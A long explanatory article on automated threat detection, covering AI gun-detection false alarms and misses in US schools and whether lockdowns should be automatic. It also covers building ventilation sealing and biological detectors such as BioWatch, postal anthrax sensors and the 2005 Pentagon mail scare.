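On the evening of 20 October 2025, four teenagers were waiting for a lift outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had been eating a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the sequence of events.

| Time | Event |
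|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two district safety officials and a police liaison review the images and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer, who calls the local police precinct because school hours are over |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

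Officers pointed guns at the teenagers and handcuffed Allen 17 minutes after trained staff had established that there was no gun. Under the district's procedure, only its central safety office could validate an alert and notify the police. The principal had received the alert for information only.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, a state watchdog, reported on its investigation in November 2025. According to the Baltimore Banner, investigators explained how the principal missed the cancellation. The principal received the alert as a text message with a link to a video, opened the link and paused the video to enlarge the image. Investigators noted that a user zooming in on a phone could overlook the separate message cancelling the alert. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and hearing from the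 police that officers had cleared the grounds.

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police, although three were enough to review it. Each extra recipient can act on an alert that colleagues have already cancelled. Even if each of 12 extra recipients did so only once in 10,000 alerts, the district could expect three or four incidents like Kenwood's over 3,000 alerts.

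The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, that staff use the company's app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that officials and police train twice a year. A designer could also make the original link open a page that shows "cancelled" above the picture.

The district said it had trained administrators and principals in person before switching the system on. Investigators could not verify this because the district supplied no attendance records. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, they also noted that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, which could create a dangerous situation. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators that month.

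The investigators found that the software had reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, and not to the bag alone. The company attributed the alert to the image quality and the way the bag was lit. It called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed, according to The Baltimore Sun (2025).

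Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software analyses objects and movement, not a person's race or gender. That doesn't rule out bias, because software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about some groups, for example if the contrast between a hand and an object affects its score. To check, someone would have to compare false alert rates between groups of pupils in similar light. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called anyone if the boys had been white, which can't be answered by examining the software.

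### The lawsuit over Kenwood

The four students sued in Baltimore County Circuit Court on 17 November 2026. Their complaint alleges that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). The defendants include the school district, the police department and Omnilert (CBS News, 2026, *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*). No court has ruled on the claims.

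In *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, Simpson (2026) summarises the students' account of the stop. They allege that at least six police cars arrived and that eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched all four. One officer allegedly thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem." If so, the officer recognised how easily a false alarm could have ended in a shooting.

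The complaint also alleges that the software gave a 90% probability of a gun, and that Omnilert's reviewers then passed the alert on. If so, the score was probably far too high for a school, where real guns are rare.

The students want damages and an order stopping the district and police from using Omnilert until they have adequate checks and training. The district stands by the system, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

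The harm at Kenwood came from sending armed officers, which happened because a person acted on out-of-date information. The case is a poor argument against either human review or automatic locks. The designated reviewers reached the right answer within two minutes, and hardly anyone would have noticed if the doors had locked at 7:04 and unlocked at 7:06.

### What thousands of alerts would have meant for the locks

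The inspector general's report also contains the best public figures on how often such a system is wrong. Since the district bought Omnilert in 2023, staff have received thousands of alerts, and fewer than 1% required them to call the police. Before those alerts reached the district, Omnilert's monitoring had already filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged, according to Matthews. Out of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four led to a call to the police.

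In their complaint, the students call this a false alarm rate of more than 99%. Matthews points out that some of the alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so the software was not wrong every time. That distinction matters less when deciding whether to lock doors, because a lockdown over a replica gun is still unnecessary.

If "thousands" means 3,000 forwarded alerts over two years, locking down a school for every one would have caused an average of about nine lockdowns a year at each of the district's 165 schools. Locking down for every object the software flagged would have caused about 227 a year at each school, or more than one per school day.

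Under the same rule, locking down on every unfiltered flag would also do more harm than good. If a missed gunman is again 1,000 times as bad as a needless lockdown, a lockdown is justified only when the chance of a real threat is above about 0.1%. Fewer than four flags in 10,000, or 0.04%, needed the police at all. Among the alerts that reach the district, the share is just under 1%, which is above the threshold. But a lockdown guards against a shooting, and most people who bring a gun to school do not fire it there. If one in 100 of the guns behind these alerts belonged to somebody about to shoot, the chance of an attack behind a forwarded alert would be less than 0.01%, a tenth of the threshold.

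Human reviewers removed most of these false alarms, but nobody knows how many real guns they dismissed, because a dismissed gun does not appear in the figures if nobody fires it. Reviewers who see hundreds of harmless images for every gun may also miss guns, as the laboratory searchers missed rare targets.

### The clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School

The district's reviewers caught the mistake at Kenwood, but a company's reviewers passed on a false alarm at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, after a pupil's clarinet was mistaken for a rifle. On 9 December 2025, police received an alert about a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon in "the position of a shouldered rifle". The school locked down, and an officer searched classrooms without finding anyone. Dispatchers then looked at the image again and told the officer that the rifle might be a band instrument. The officer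 found the pupil in the band room, dressed as a soldier from a Christmas film for a themed dress-up day.

Trained employees at ZeroEyes, which runs the system, check each image before the company sends an alert. In The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo said, "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school." He argued that the pupil had held the clarinet like a rifle and that sending the police was better than not sending them. He said superintendents and police chiefs want an alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt".

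Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, who has studied school security systems, replied that human review offers little protection because a reviewer who sees a computer alert for a gun, and knows that seconds may matter, will "err on the side of saying it's a weapon". Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network said that false reports make people less responsive to alarms over time and create danger when armed police arrive looking for a gunman.

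Alaimo's defence is reasonable for this image. A figure in a tactical vest who seems to be aiming a rifle down a corridor is far more alarming than a teenager with something in his hand, and most reviewers would probably have raised the alarm. Marlow's description also does not fit every reviewer, since Baltimore County's staff dismissed more than 99% of the alerts they received.

The weakness in Alaimo's position is that ZeroEyes may lose its business if it misses a gunman, while false alarms mostly harm pupils. A company in that position will tend to set its threshold for raising an alarm lower than a school would if the school took all the harm into account. The principal of Lawton Chiles asked parents to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon", which put part of the blame on a boy who told police he hadn't realised how he was holding the clarinet.

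It is unclear whether anyone at the school approved the lockdown. The principal's letter to families refers to "an automated system" and to an instrument that "triggered the Code Red to activate", which could describe an automatic lockdown or a staff member reacting to the alert. The dispatchers corrected the reviewers' mistake using the same image, but they had more time to examine it.

### The gun that the cameras missed at Antioch

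In January 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, killed a 16-year-old classmate, Josselin Corea Escalante, and then himself. The school's cameras ran Omnilert software, which did not detect the pistol. CNN reported that the shooter was too far from the cameras, according to The Washington Post.

Software that detects guns in camera images works best against large weapons carried openly near the camera, because a gun takes up fewer pixels the farther away it is. A camera that records 1,920 pixels across a 90-degree view covers a strip 20 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres, so a pistol 20 centimetres long takes up about 19 pixels. At 30 metres the pistol takes up about six, too few to distinguish it from a phone, while a 90-centimetre rifle takes up about 29. The software cannot find a pistol in a bag at any distance.

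In May 2026, a pupil injured at Antioch sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system. The complaint alleges that Omnilert did not disclose enough about limits such as camera placement, lighting and distance. No court has upheld this allegation.

Automatic locking would have made no difference at Antioch before the first shot, because the software never raised an alarm. A gunshot sensor could have reacted, but the shooting was in the cafeteria, where locked doors would not have separated the victims from the gunman. With such a sensor, the rest of the school would have had an earlier warning.

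Lowering the threshold might have caught the pistol if a camera had recorded enough of it, but it would also have caused more false alarms at every school using that setting. More cameras would help with distance without raising the false alarm rate per image, though the system would have more images to misread.

### A detector that a Pennsylvania school held back

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried a different kind of sensor, designed to detect hidden weapons. CurvePoint, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the system, called Wi-AI. Small devices near the entrances measure how people and the objects they carry change the path of Wi-Fi signals, and software looks for patterns that it associates with weapons. Hempfield joined a pilot that CurvePoint expected to include 15 districts (Reese (2025), in *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in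 piloting AI weapon detector*).

By November 2026 the school had switched off the detectors. The detectors had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The district had hoped for 95% accuracy, but its superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said, "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much." CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, blamed "environmental challenges" and said that Hempfield had been a test site rather than a working installation. The district will get a refund and has kept its older walk-through detector.

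Even 95% accuracy would have been too low for locking doors automatically. If it meant a false alarm for one in 20 harmless pupils, a school with 1,000 pupils would have had about 50 false alarms every morning. Guards could respond to that many by searching bags, but the school could not lock down for each one.

Hempfield still handled the trial better than most buyers of such equipment. It tested the detectors on its own pupils and their water bottles before relying on them, and stopped when they failed. A company demonstration in an empty corridor would not have revealed these failures.

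### Vendors' figures and independent ones

Nobody appears to have published an independent test that gives both the detection rate and the false alarm rate of camera gun detection in working schools. Most figures come from companies, and each covers only part of what a school needs to know.

| Figure | Who supplied it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 weapons detected in three years | ZeroEyes | False alarms and missed guns |
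| Over 300 types of gun recognised | ZeroEyes representative | How reliably, and at what distance |
| Lockdown in about three seconds | Colorado district, in a case study | How often the sensors are wrong |
| Six real firearms found in one district | Trade magazine | The district's name and its number of alarms |
| 96% of flagged objects filtered out | State inspector general | Whether any were real guns |
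| Fewer than 1% of forwarded alerts needing police | State inspector general | How many involved a real gun |
| Accuracy "not near 95%" | School superintendent | The actual rates of misses and false alarms |

*Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026), an article in the security trade press, is the source for the six firearms. Finding them is a benefit even if none of their owners meant to shoot anyone. But without the number of alarms, a school cannot tell whether staff checked ten images or 10,000 to find them.

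ZeroEyes's total averages about one weapon a day across the 48 states where customers use its product. It comes without a comparison to the guns that people found by other means or that cameras missed. In *Hempfield Area schools awaiting funding for weapons detector upgrades* (Maruca), the ZeroEyes representative who made the claim about 300 types of gun conceded, "We are not the end-all be-all to every type of shooting."

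David Riedman, who founded a database of American school shootings, calls gun-detection systems "unproven technologies". He worked briefly for ZeroEyes in 2023 until the company ended his employment, so he has inside knowledge and a possible grievance. Whatever his motives, the lack of public tests supports his description. Baltimore County officials told a councilman that Omnilert had helped prevent bad outcomes in some cases, but they published no count. Mark Conway, a member of Baltimore's city council, called for stricter vetting "before we subordinate public safety decisions to algorithms" (ArcaMax).

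The inspector general's figures are the most trustworthy in the table because the office had nothing to sell and could demand records. However, they cover only one product in one district, and they count calls to the police rather than guns. The AI Incident Database's *Baltimore County Public Schools community* page also lists a false Omnilert alert at Parkville High, another school in the district, where staff reportedly moved pupils in response.

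### What lockdowns and false alarms do to pupils

Researchers have studied lockdown drills much more than false lockdowns. *Impacts of School Shooter Drills on the Psychological Well-Being of American K-12 School Communities* (Mai ElSherief and colleagues, 2021) compared social media posts from 114 school communities in the 90 days before and after a drill. Signs of depression in the posts rose by 39%, and signs of stress and anxiety by 42%. Software inferred these signs from the wording of posts by pupils, parents and teachers, so they are not diagnoses. The researchers worked with Everytown, a group that campaigns for gun control.

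An earlier experiment found less harm. Elizabeth Zhe and Amanda Nickerson (2007) randomly assigned 74 children aged roughly nine to twelve to an intruder drill or a lesson on another subject. The children who did the drill knew more about what to do and were no more anxious than the others. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of the drill's effects, but the sample was small and the drill was calm and carefully explained.

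The difference may lie in how adults run the drill. Sheridan has held drills without warning pupils, and when the local police take part, an officer runs through the building firing blanks. A false lockdown is much closer to those drills than to a lesson, because the staff do not know the alarm is false and so cannot tell the children.

Direct evidence on false alarms is mostly anecdotal. Allen went into therapy after Kenwood and avoided the benches where police had handcuffed him, according to his grandfather. His case shows how severe the harm can be when armed officers confront a child, but it is weak evidence of how a false alarm affects a pupil who spends 20 minutes under a desk and then learns that the reported gun was a clarinet.

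Repeated alarms can also weaken the response to a real one. In the three months before the Uvalde shooting, the school district had about 47 lockdowns or similar alerts, roughly 90% of them caused by police chases in the area. The Texas House committee concluded that staff had begun treating alerts less urgently. The committee made this judgement after the shooting and about only one district, but it matches the laboratory finding that people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms prove true.

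Automatic locks have an advantage here because they can secure a door whether or not the teacher takes the alarm seriously. They lose that advantage if people tamper with them, and a teacher who has lost nine lessons to false alarms may well wedge the door open. The committee also found that staff in Uvalde knew a classroom door did not lock properly, which no sensor would have fixed.

### What would justify automatic locking

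The case for automatic lockdown is strongest with gunshot sensors, because a shot inside a school is a much more reliable sign of an attack than an object that looks like a gun. Suppose one school in 2,000 has an indoor shooting each year, the sensors would detect nearly all of them, and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false lockdown. Automatic locking is then worthwhile if each school has fewer than about one false lockdown every two years. If locking and warning prevent only a tenth of the harm, the limit drops to one every 20 years.

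A district could measure the false-alarm rate cheaply by running the sensors with the locks and loudspeakers disconnected and logging each time the system would have triggered them. Six school-years without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per school every two years, and 60 would show that it is below one every 20 years. A district with Baltimore County's 165 schools could collect 60 school-years of data in a few months by monitoring them all.

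Testing for missed gunshots needs people who do not work for the supplier. During a school holiday, they could fire blanks in corridors, in classrooms and behind closed doors, and between shots slam lockers, burst balloons and set off fireworks. If the sensors detected all of 300 shots, the testers could be 95% confident that the sensors miss fewer than 1% of similar shots. Blanks do not sound exactly like live rounds, so the testers would also have to fire some live rounds on a range.

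Cameras need more testing. Testers could carry replica pistols and rifles past them at several distances, in good and bad light, and do the same with pupils' ordinary belongings for comparison. A second team should recheck a random sample of the images that reviewers dismissed, to find out how often reviewers reject a real gun.

A school can reasonably use quiet locking even if its cameras are imperfect. Suppose that a forwarded alert has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preceding a shooting, that waiting two minutes for a reviewer would forfeit half the benefit of locking, and that the reviewer later cancels 90% of false alarms. If a miss is again 1,000 times as bad as a full false lockdown, locking first is better when two minutes behind a locked door does less than about 5.6% of the harm of a full lockdown. That is plausible if the corridor doors close quietly and staff receive a text message,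 but much less plausible if a loudspeaker announcement sends every child into hiding. If locking averts only a tenth of the harm of a shooting, the limit falls to about 0.6%, which even quiet locking might exceed at a school that had several alerts a month.

Schools could test how much the announcement matters by randomly assigning some buildings to use loudspeakers and others to notify only staff at first. After each false alarm, researchers would compare absences, visits to the school nurse and requests for counselling over the following month. Many schools would have to take part, because a good system should produce few false alarms.

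None of this evidence justifies sending armed police automatically on a camera alert. A person can check the image while officers are driving to the school, so approval need not take much time, as long as the officers learn of any cancellation before they arrive. At Lawton Chiles, the correction reached the officer by radio during the search. At Kenwood, safety staff had cancelled the alert 11 minutes before the principal reported the alert to police, so a dispatcher who could see its status could have told the officers it was cancelled before they set out.

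## Should a building seal itself against an airborne threat?

Locked doors can keep out a gunman but not a poisonous gas or a cloud of anthrax spores, because a building's fans keep drawing in outside air and moving it from room to room. A computer can stop the fans within seconds, and a guard can restart them almost as fast. Deciding whether people should stay inside or leave is much harder, because the right choice depends on where the gas or spores are.

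### How sealing a building reduces exposure

A large building usually has several air-handling units. Each one mixes outdoor air with air returning from a group of rooms, filters the mixture and blows it back into those rooms. A sensor in the outdoor intake can detect a cloud from outside, and a sensor in the return duct can detect a release indoors. The control system can then stop the fans, close the dampers (movable plates inside the ducts) or send the air through finer filters. In many buildings, a smoke detector in a duct already stops the fan during a fire so that it doesn't spread the smoke.

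If a hazardous cloud is outdoors, people are usually safer inside a sealed building. If the release is indoors, sealing the building traps the occupants with the agent, so they should leave the affected area. Stopping the fans slows the agent's spread while they do. If an automated system mistakes an outdoor release for an indoor one, its evacuation order could send people out into the cloud.

A simple model shows how quickly a building has to react to an outdoor cloud. Suppose that the cloud surrounds the building for 30 minutes, the fans replace the indoor air twice an hour, and leaks replace only a fifth of it per hour once the fans stop and the dampers close. If nothing filters the poison out, its indoor concentration after t hours, as a share of the outdoor concentration, is

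1 − e^(−a × t)

where a is the number of air changes per hour. Adding up the exposure over the half-hour gives these results.

| When the building seals | Exposure indoors, as a share of exposure outdoors |
|---|---|
| At once | 5% |
| After 1 minute | 8% |
| After 5 minutes | 17% |
| After 15 minutes | 31% |
| Never | 37% |

In this example, a guard who takes a minute to check the alarm does little harm, but a five-minute check more than triples the exposure. If people stay in the sealed building for two hours after the cloud has passed, their exposure rises from 5% to 36%, because the poison that leaked in is slow to leak out. An automatic system that seals a building therefore also needs a rule for airing it afterwards.

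### Detecting in time to warn people

The US National Research Council's *Sensor Systems for Biological Agent Attacks* (2005) distinguishes "detect-to-warn" systems, which are fast enough to keep people from breathing the agent, from systems that only help doctors identify whom to treat. A detect-to-warn system has to collect a sample, analyse it and start the response within three to five minutes, preferably in about one.

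Slower detection is still useful for anthrax, because symptoms typically appear four to six days after someone inhales the spores, and antibiotics taken before then can prevent the disease. But some nerve agents can kill within minutes, so a laboratory result two hours later is too late to help the people who breathed them in.

The panel found that the fastest biological detectors were also the least certain. These were the figures in 2005:

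| Detector | Time for a result | False alarms | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle detector | About 1 minute | One to tens a day outdoors | Biological particles of any kind |
| Antibody test | About 15 minutes | About 1 in 1,000 tests | Agents for which it has an antibody |
| DNA test | 15 to 60 minutes | About 1 in 100,000 tests | Agents whose genetic sequence it has on file |

A particle detector shines an ultraviolet laser on particles and measures the glow that biological molecules give off. It cannot distinguish a dangerous bacterium from a harmless one, and a crowd walking through a lobby can temporarily raise the count of harmless particles at least tenfold. An alarm threshold high enough to prevent false alarms from crowds would miss smaller releases. The National Research Council expected detectors to work much better indoors than outdoors, because filtered air contains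 fewer particles, but it had little data on ordinary buildings.

Its solution was to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak signal would start "low-regret" responses, such as stopping the fans or sterilising the air, while a strong one would start "high-regret" responses, such as evacuating the building or telling everyone to shelter. After any alarm, a DNA test would check an air sample within about 15 minutes.

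### How many false shutdowns a year?

The panel aimed for about one false alarm per million samples, which it equated to roughly one a year. A detector that samples once a minute takes 525,600 samples a year.

| False alarms per sample | False alarms a year, one sample a minute | False alarms a year, one sample every 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 526 | 35 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.3 | 0.35 |
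| 1 in 1 million | 0.53 | 0.04 |

These figures are for one detector. A building with a detector in each of ten air-handling zones would have ten times as many false alarms, or about five a year even if every detector met the target.

The cost rule can be used to estimate how many false alarms are tolerable. Suppose that 1,000 people work in a building that terrorists attack once in 10,000 years, and that a prompt response would save 50 lives, or about 17.5 million hours at 40 years each. If stopping the fans for 15 minutes bothers people as much as losing a minute each, the total loss is about 17 hours. Stopping them automatically is then worthwhile if it causes fewer than about 100 false shutdowns a year. An evacuation that takes an hour of everyone's time uses 1,000 hours, so automatic evacuation is worthwhile only if there are fewer than two false alarms a year.

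All of these inputs are invented, and the chance of an attack matters most. The panel had high-value buildings in mind. If an ordinary office faces an attack once in a million years, the limits fall to about one false shutdown a year and one false evacuation every 57 years.

A pair of detectors could stay within both limits at the more threatened building. If a particle detector stopped the fans 90 times a year and an antibody test then wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 1,000, there would be a false evacuation about every 11 years, assuming the two detectors' errors were independent. But evacuation would have to wait for the antibody test, which took about 15 minutes in 2005.

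### BioWatch's positive results

BioWatch, the largest American system for detecting a biological attack, is too slow to warn a building to seal itself in time. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run it since 2003. It draws air through filters for 24 hours at a time, and workers then take the filters to a laboratory for a DNA test. If someone released an agent just after a filter change, a day would pass before workers collected the filter.

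Between 2003 and 2014, BioWatch laboratories reported 149 positive results, none of which came from an attack. In October 2003, for example, filters in Houston picked up traces of the bacterium that causes tularemia, but nobody fell ill. Officials objected to calling such results false positives, because the tests had often correctly detected DNA from bacteria that live naturally in the soil or from close relatives of the target. That is a fair defence of the laboratories, but detecting a harmless soil bacterium is still a false alarm for anyone deciding whether to evacuate a city.

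If the network analysed around 600 filters a day, 149 positives in 12 years is a low error rate of about one in 18,000 tests. Attacks are so rare that, even at this rate, every positive was false. Local health officials looked for other evidence, such as sick patients, before acting, and did not order mass evacuations or hand out emergency drugs. If BioWatch had triggered those responses automatically, there would have been one about every month somewhere in the country.

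DHS tried to build a faster version, Generation 3, which would have tested the air inside each machine and produced a result within six hours, instead of as many as 36. Even six hours would have been too slow to warn anyone in the path of a cloud. In Defense Daily's *As Phase I of Bio Watch Winds Down*, a DHS official said there was every indication that the prototypes had "worked well" in field tests. DHS cancelled the project in April 2014, after a study did not show that the benefits justified the cost, which auditors had put at $5.8 billion. It later paused another replacement, Biodefense in the 21st Century, while it reassessed what it needed, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*.

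The old system was therefore still running in more than 30 metropolitan areas in April 2026, when DHS's *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026* offered local agencies up to $10 million to operate the samplers until 31 July. In May, *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026) reported that the office responsible for BioWatch no longer existed and that DHS had spread its work among other agencies. It is unclear which of them now runs the samplers. In November, the defence analyst Al Mauroni was still disputing a newspaper article's criticism that the government had not modernised BioWatch enough (*Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, 2026).

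DHS is looking for better software and has chosen eight finalists in a contest for algorithms that can find known and unknown threats in genetic data from the environment, according to Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026). Such software could recognise an engineered microbe that is missing from today's libraries. It would not by itself make detection fast enough to warn people, because a machine must first collect the sample and read its DNA.

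### Anthrax detectors at the post office

After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, the US Postal Service put automatic detectors where letters are most likely to release spores. *Workplace issues*, a guide from the letter carriers' union NALC, explains that each detector collects air as mail passes through a cancelling machine, traps the particles in sterile water and injects the liquid into a cartridge for a DNA test. A computer at the site raises the alarm if the test finds a match.

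In April 2004 the Postal Service delayed the national rollout of its detectors after inconclusive results at several of 15 pilot sites (Semiconductor Digest (2004)). An inconclusive test gives no protection, though it differs from a false alarm. The Postal Service later installed the detectors in plants nationwide (USPS, *Biohazard Detection System*).

This problem is easier than BioWatch's because the detector looks mainly for one microbe at a known place, and the workers in the building can leave quickly. If 250 plants each ran ten tests a day, with one false alarm per 100,000 tests, there would be about nine false alarms a year nationwide. Testing for more than one piece of the anthrax genome would reduce that further. Nine brief evacuations a year would be a modest disruption, but there seems to be no independent public record of how many have occurred.

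### The Pentagon mail alarm of March 2005

The Pentagon relied on a commercial laboratory instead of an automatic detector. Each day, its contractor's staff swabbed four filters under the mail-screening table and sent the swabs to the laboratory. The mail was supposed to stay in a locked room until the results came back negative. GAO's *Mail Security* (2006) reconstructs what happened when a result came back positive.

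| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 11 March, about 4 p.m. | The laboratory reports anthrax on one of the four swabs from Thursday's mail; the contractor's director orders more tests but does not tell the Pentagon |
| Monday 14 March, about 6:30 a.m. | A supervisor misunderstands the director, and staff release Thursday's mail |
| About 9:10 a.m. | The laboratory reports a second positive result |
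| About 9:25 a.m. | The contractor tells the Pentagon, where workers have already collected some of the mail |
| Afternoon | Pentagon doctors start giving antibiotics to about 889 people |
| Wednesday 16 March, evening | Further tests find no anthrax |

Officials suspected that laboratory contamination had caused the positive results. If so, retesting the same sample would have repeated the mistake.

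FBI agents doubted the alarm early on, because spores spread widely and a real release should have contaminated all four filters. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose each filter had a 90% chance of catching spores from a real release, the laboratory wrongly reported anthrax in 1 of every 1,000 clean samples, and the results were independent. Exactly one of the four swabs would then test positive in 0.36% of real releases and on 0.40% of harmless days, so that result would hardly change the odds of an attack. A very small leak might reach only one filter, which is why the FBI also considered that Friday's mail had tested negative.

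The same afternoon, an alarm sounded on a mail-screening cabinet at the Skyline Complex, an office development about five miles away that had received some of the Pentagon's mail. Emergency crews closed the complex, secured its exits, shut down the lifts and ventilation, and decontaminated some of the employees. The next day officials learned that blocked airflow had set off the alarm. Neither the cabinet's users nor the emergency crews had known that it could not detect anthrax.

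The antibiotics were a defensible precaution against a disease that can kill, but GAO concluded that most of the Pentagon employees who took them might not have needed to if the department had first discussed the test results with other agencies. Quarantining the mail was the mildest step and the one that most needed automating. If the storage room had had an electronic lock that opened only after the laboratory recorded a negative result for that day's mail, the mail would have stayed in quarantine all weekend, and a false alarm would only have delayed some letters.

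### Keeping air out without locking people in

The Skyline crews secured the exits because of a blocked filter. Fire codes exist partly to stop a building's owner from doing the same thing automatically. American codes generally require exit doors to open from the inside without a key or special knowledge. They allow some electric locks on exits, but many of these must release when the fire alarm sounds or the power fails.

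The rules for stairwells are slightly different. iDigHardware (2018), a website about door hardware, explains that if owners lock stair doors so that people on the stairs cannot enter another floor, someone must be able to unlock them from a central point. The International Building Code, on which most American codes draw, does not require these doors to unlock when a fire alarm goes off.

A building can still seal itself against gas, because a closed door with a good seal keeps air out even if anyone can push it open. Conflicting instructions are a harder problem. A fire alarm signals people to leave, which is dangerous if there is a toxic cloud outside or a gunman in the corridor.

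People died because of that conflict in the 2018 Parkland school shooting. The state commission's report found that gunfire on the ground floor had set off the fire alarm. According to the Florida Department of Law Enforcement, muzzle flash, gun smoke or dust from the ceiling tiles had interrupted a beam of light in a hallway detector. The alarm sounded about a minute after the first shots. Campus Safety's *Fact Check* corrects the persistent story that the gunman pulled the alarm himself.

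On the second floor, people hid in their classrooms, and the gunman's six shots there hit nobody. On the third floor, well over 100 students filled the hallway as if for a fire drill. Some could not get back into a classroom because the door had locked automatically behind them. The gunman killed six people on that floor. The MSDHS Public Safety Commission's *Draft Findings & Recommendations* (2019) found that every teacher in the building who sheltered had heard gunfire first, and every teacher who evacuated had heard the fire alarm first.

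Investigators noted that the Parkland alarm had sounded without delay, which they called "not a preferred practice". Some fire panels give trained staff 15 seconds to acknowledge a detector and up to three minutes to check for a fire before the alarm sounds. A three-minute pause at Parkland would have lasted until after the gunman opened fire on the third floor, so more students might still have been in their classrooms by then. However, these panels normally end the pause if a second detector reacts, and dust could have set off several detectors. In a real fire, the pause would delay people's escape by up to three minutes.

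A spoken message is a better remedy because it can tell people whether to leave or stay, but the school had no loudspeakers in its hallways. A designer could make the fire panel release the locks immediately but let a guard replace the evacuation message if a gunshot or air sensor has also raised an alarm.

### Responses mild enough to automate

Stopping the fans, closing the outdoor dampers, collecting an air sample and holding suspect mail are good candidates for automation, because people can undo them quickly and hardly notice a false alarm. But laboratories and hospital isolation rooms need separate controls, because their fans keep dangerous air from leaking into the corridor.

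A person, not an automated system, should normally decide whether people evacuate or shelter, because the right choice depends on where the release is and a wrong one can put them in greater danger. With a fast-acting gas, there may be no time to wait for that decision. The system could then reasonably play a recorded instruction to leave one room if two different kinds of detector in that room gave strong alarms and the detectors at the outdoor intake stayed clear. No sensor should ever lock an exit. Antibiotics can wait at least until the two-hour test is complete.

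Engineers could test a building's detectors for false alarms in the same way as a school's gunshot sensors, with the fans and loudspeakers disconnected. Eleven days without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 100 a year, the limit for stopping the fans in the earlier example. The limit for automatic evacuation is fewer than two a year, and showing that the detectors meet it would take about 20 months without a false alarm. Even if the detectors will only stop the fans, engineers should test them for a full year, because pollen, heating and building work change what is in the air.

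They would also have to test for misses by releasing a harmless tracer at the intake and in different rooms. The tracer would also show how fast air leaks in after the dampers close, and whether a damper that has not moved for years still closes. *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that DHS plans to add testing and evaluation sites for biological detection. Some of those sites should be ordinary occupied buildings, because crowds, cleaning and cooking produce false alarms that would not occur in a clean test chamber.
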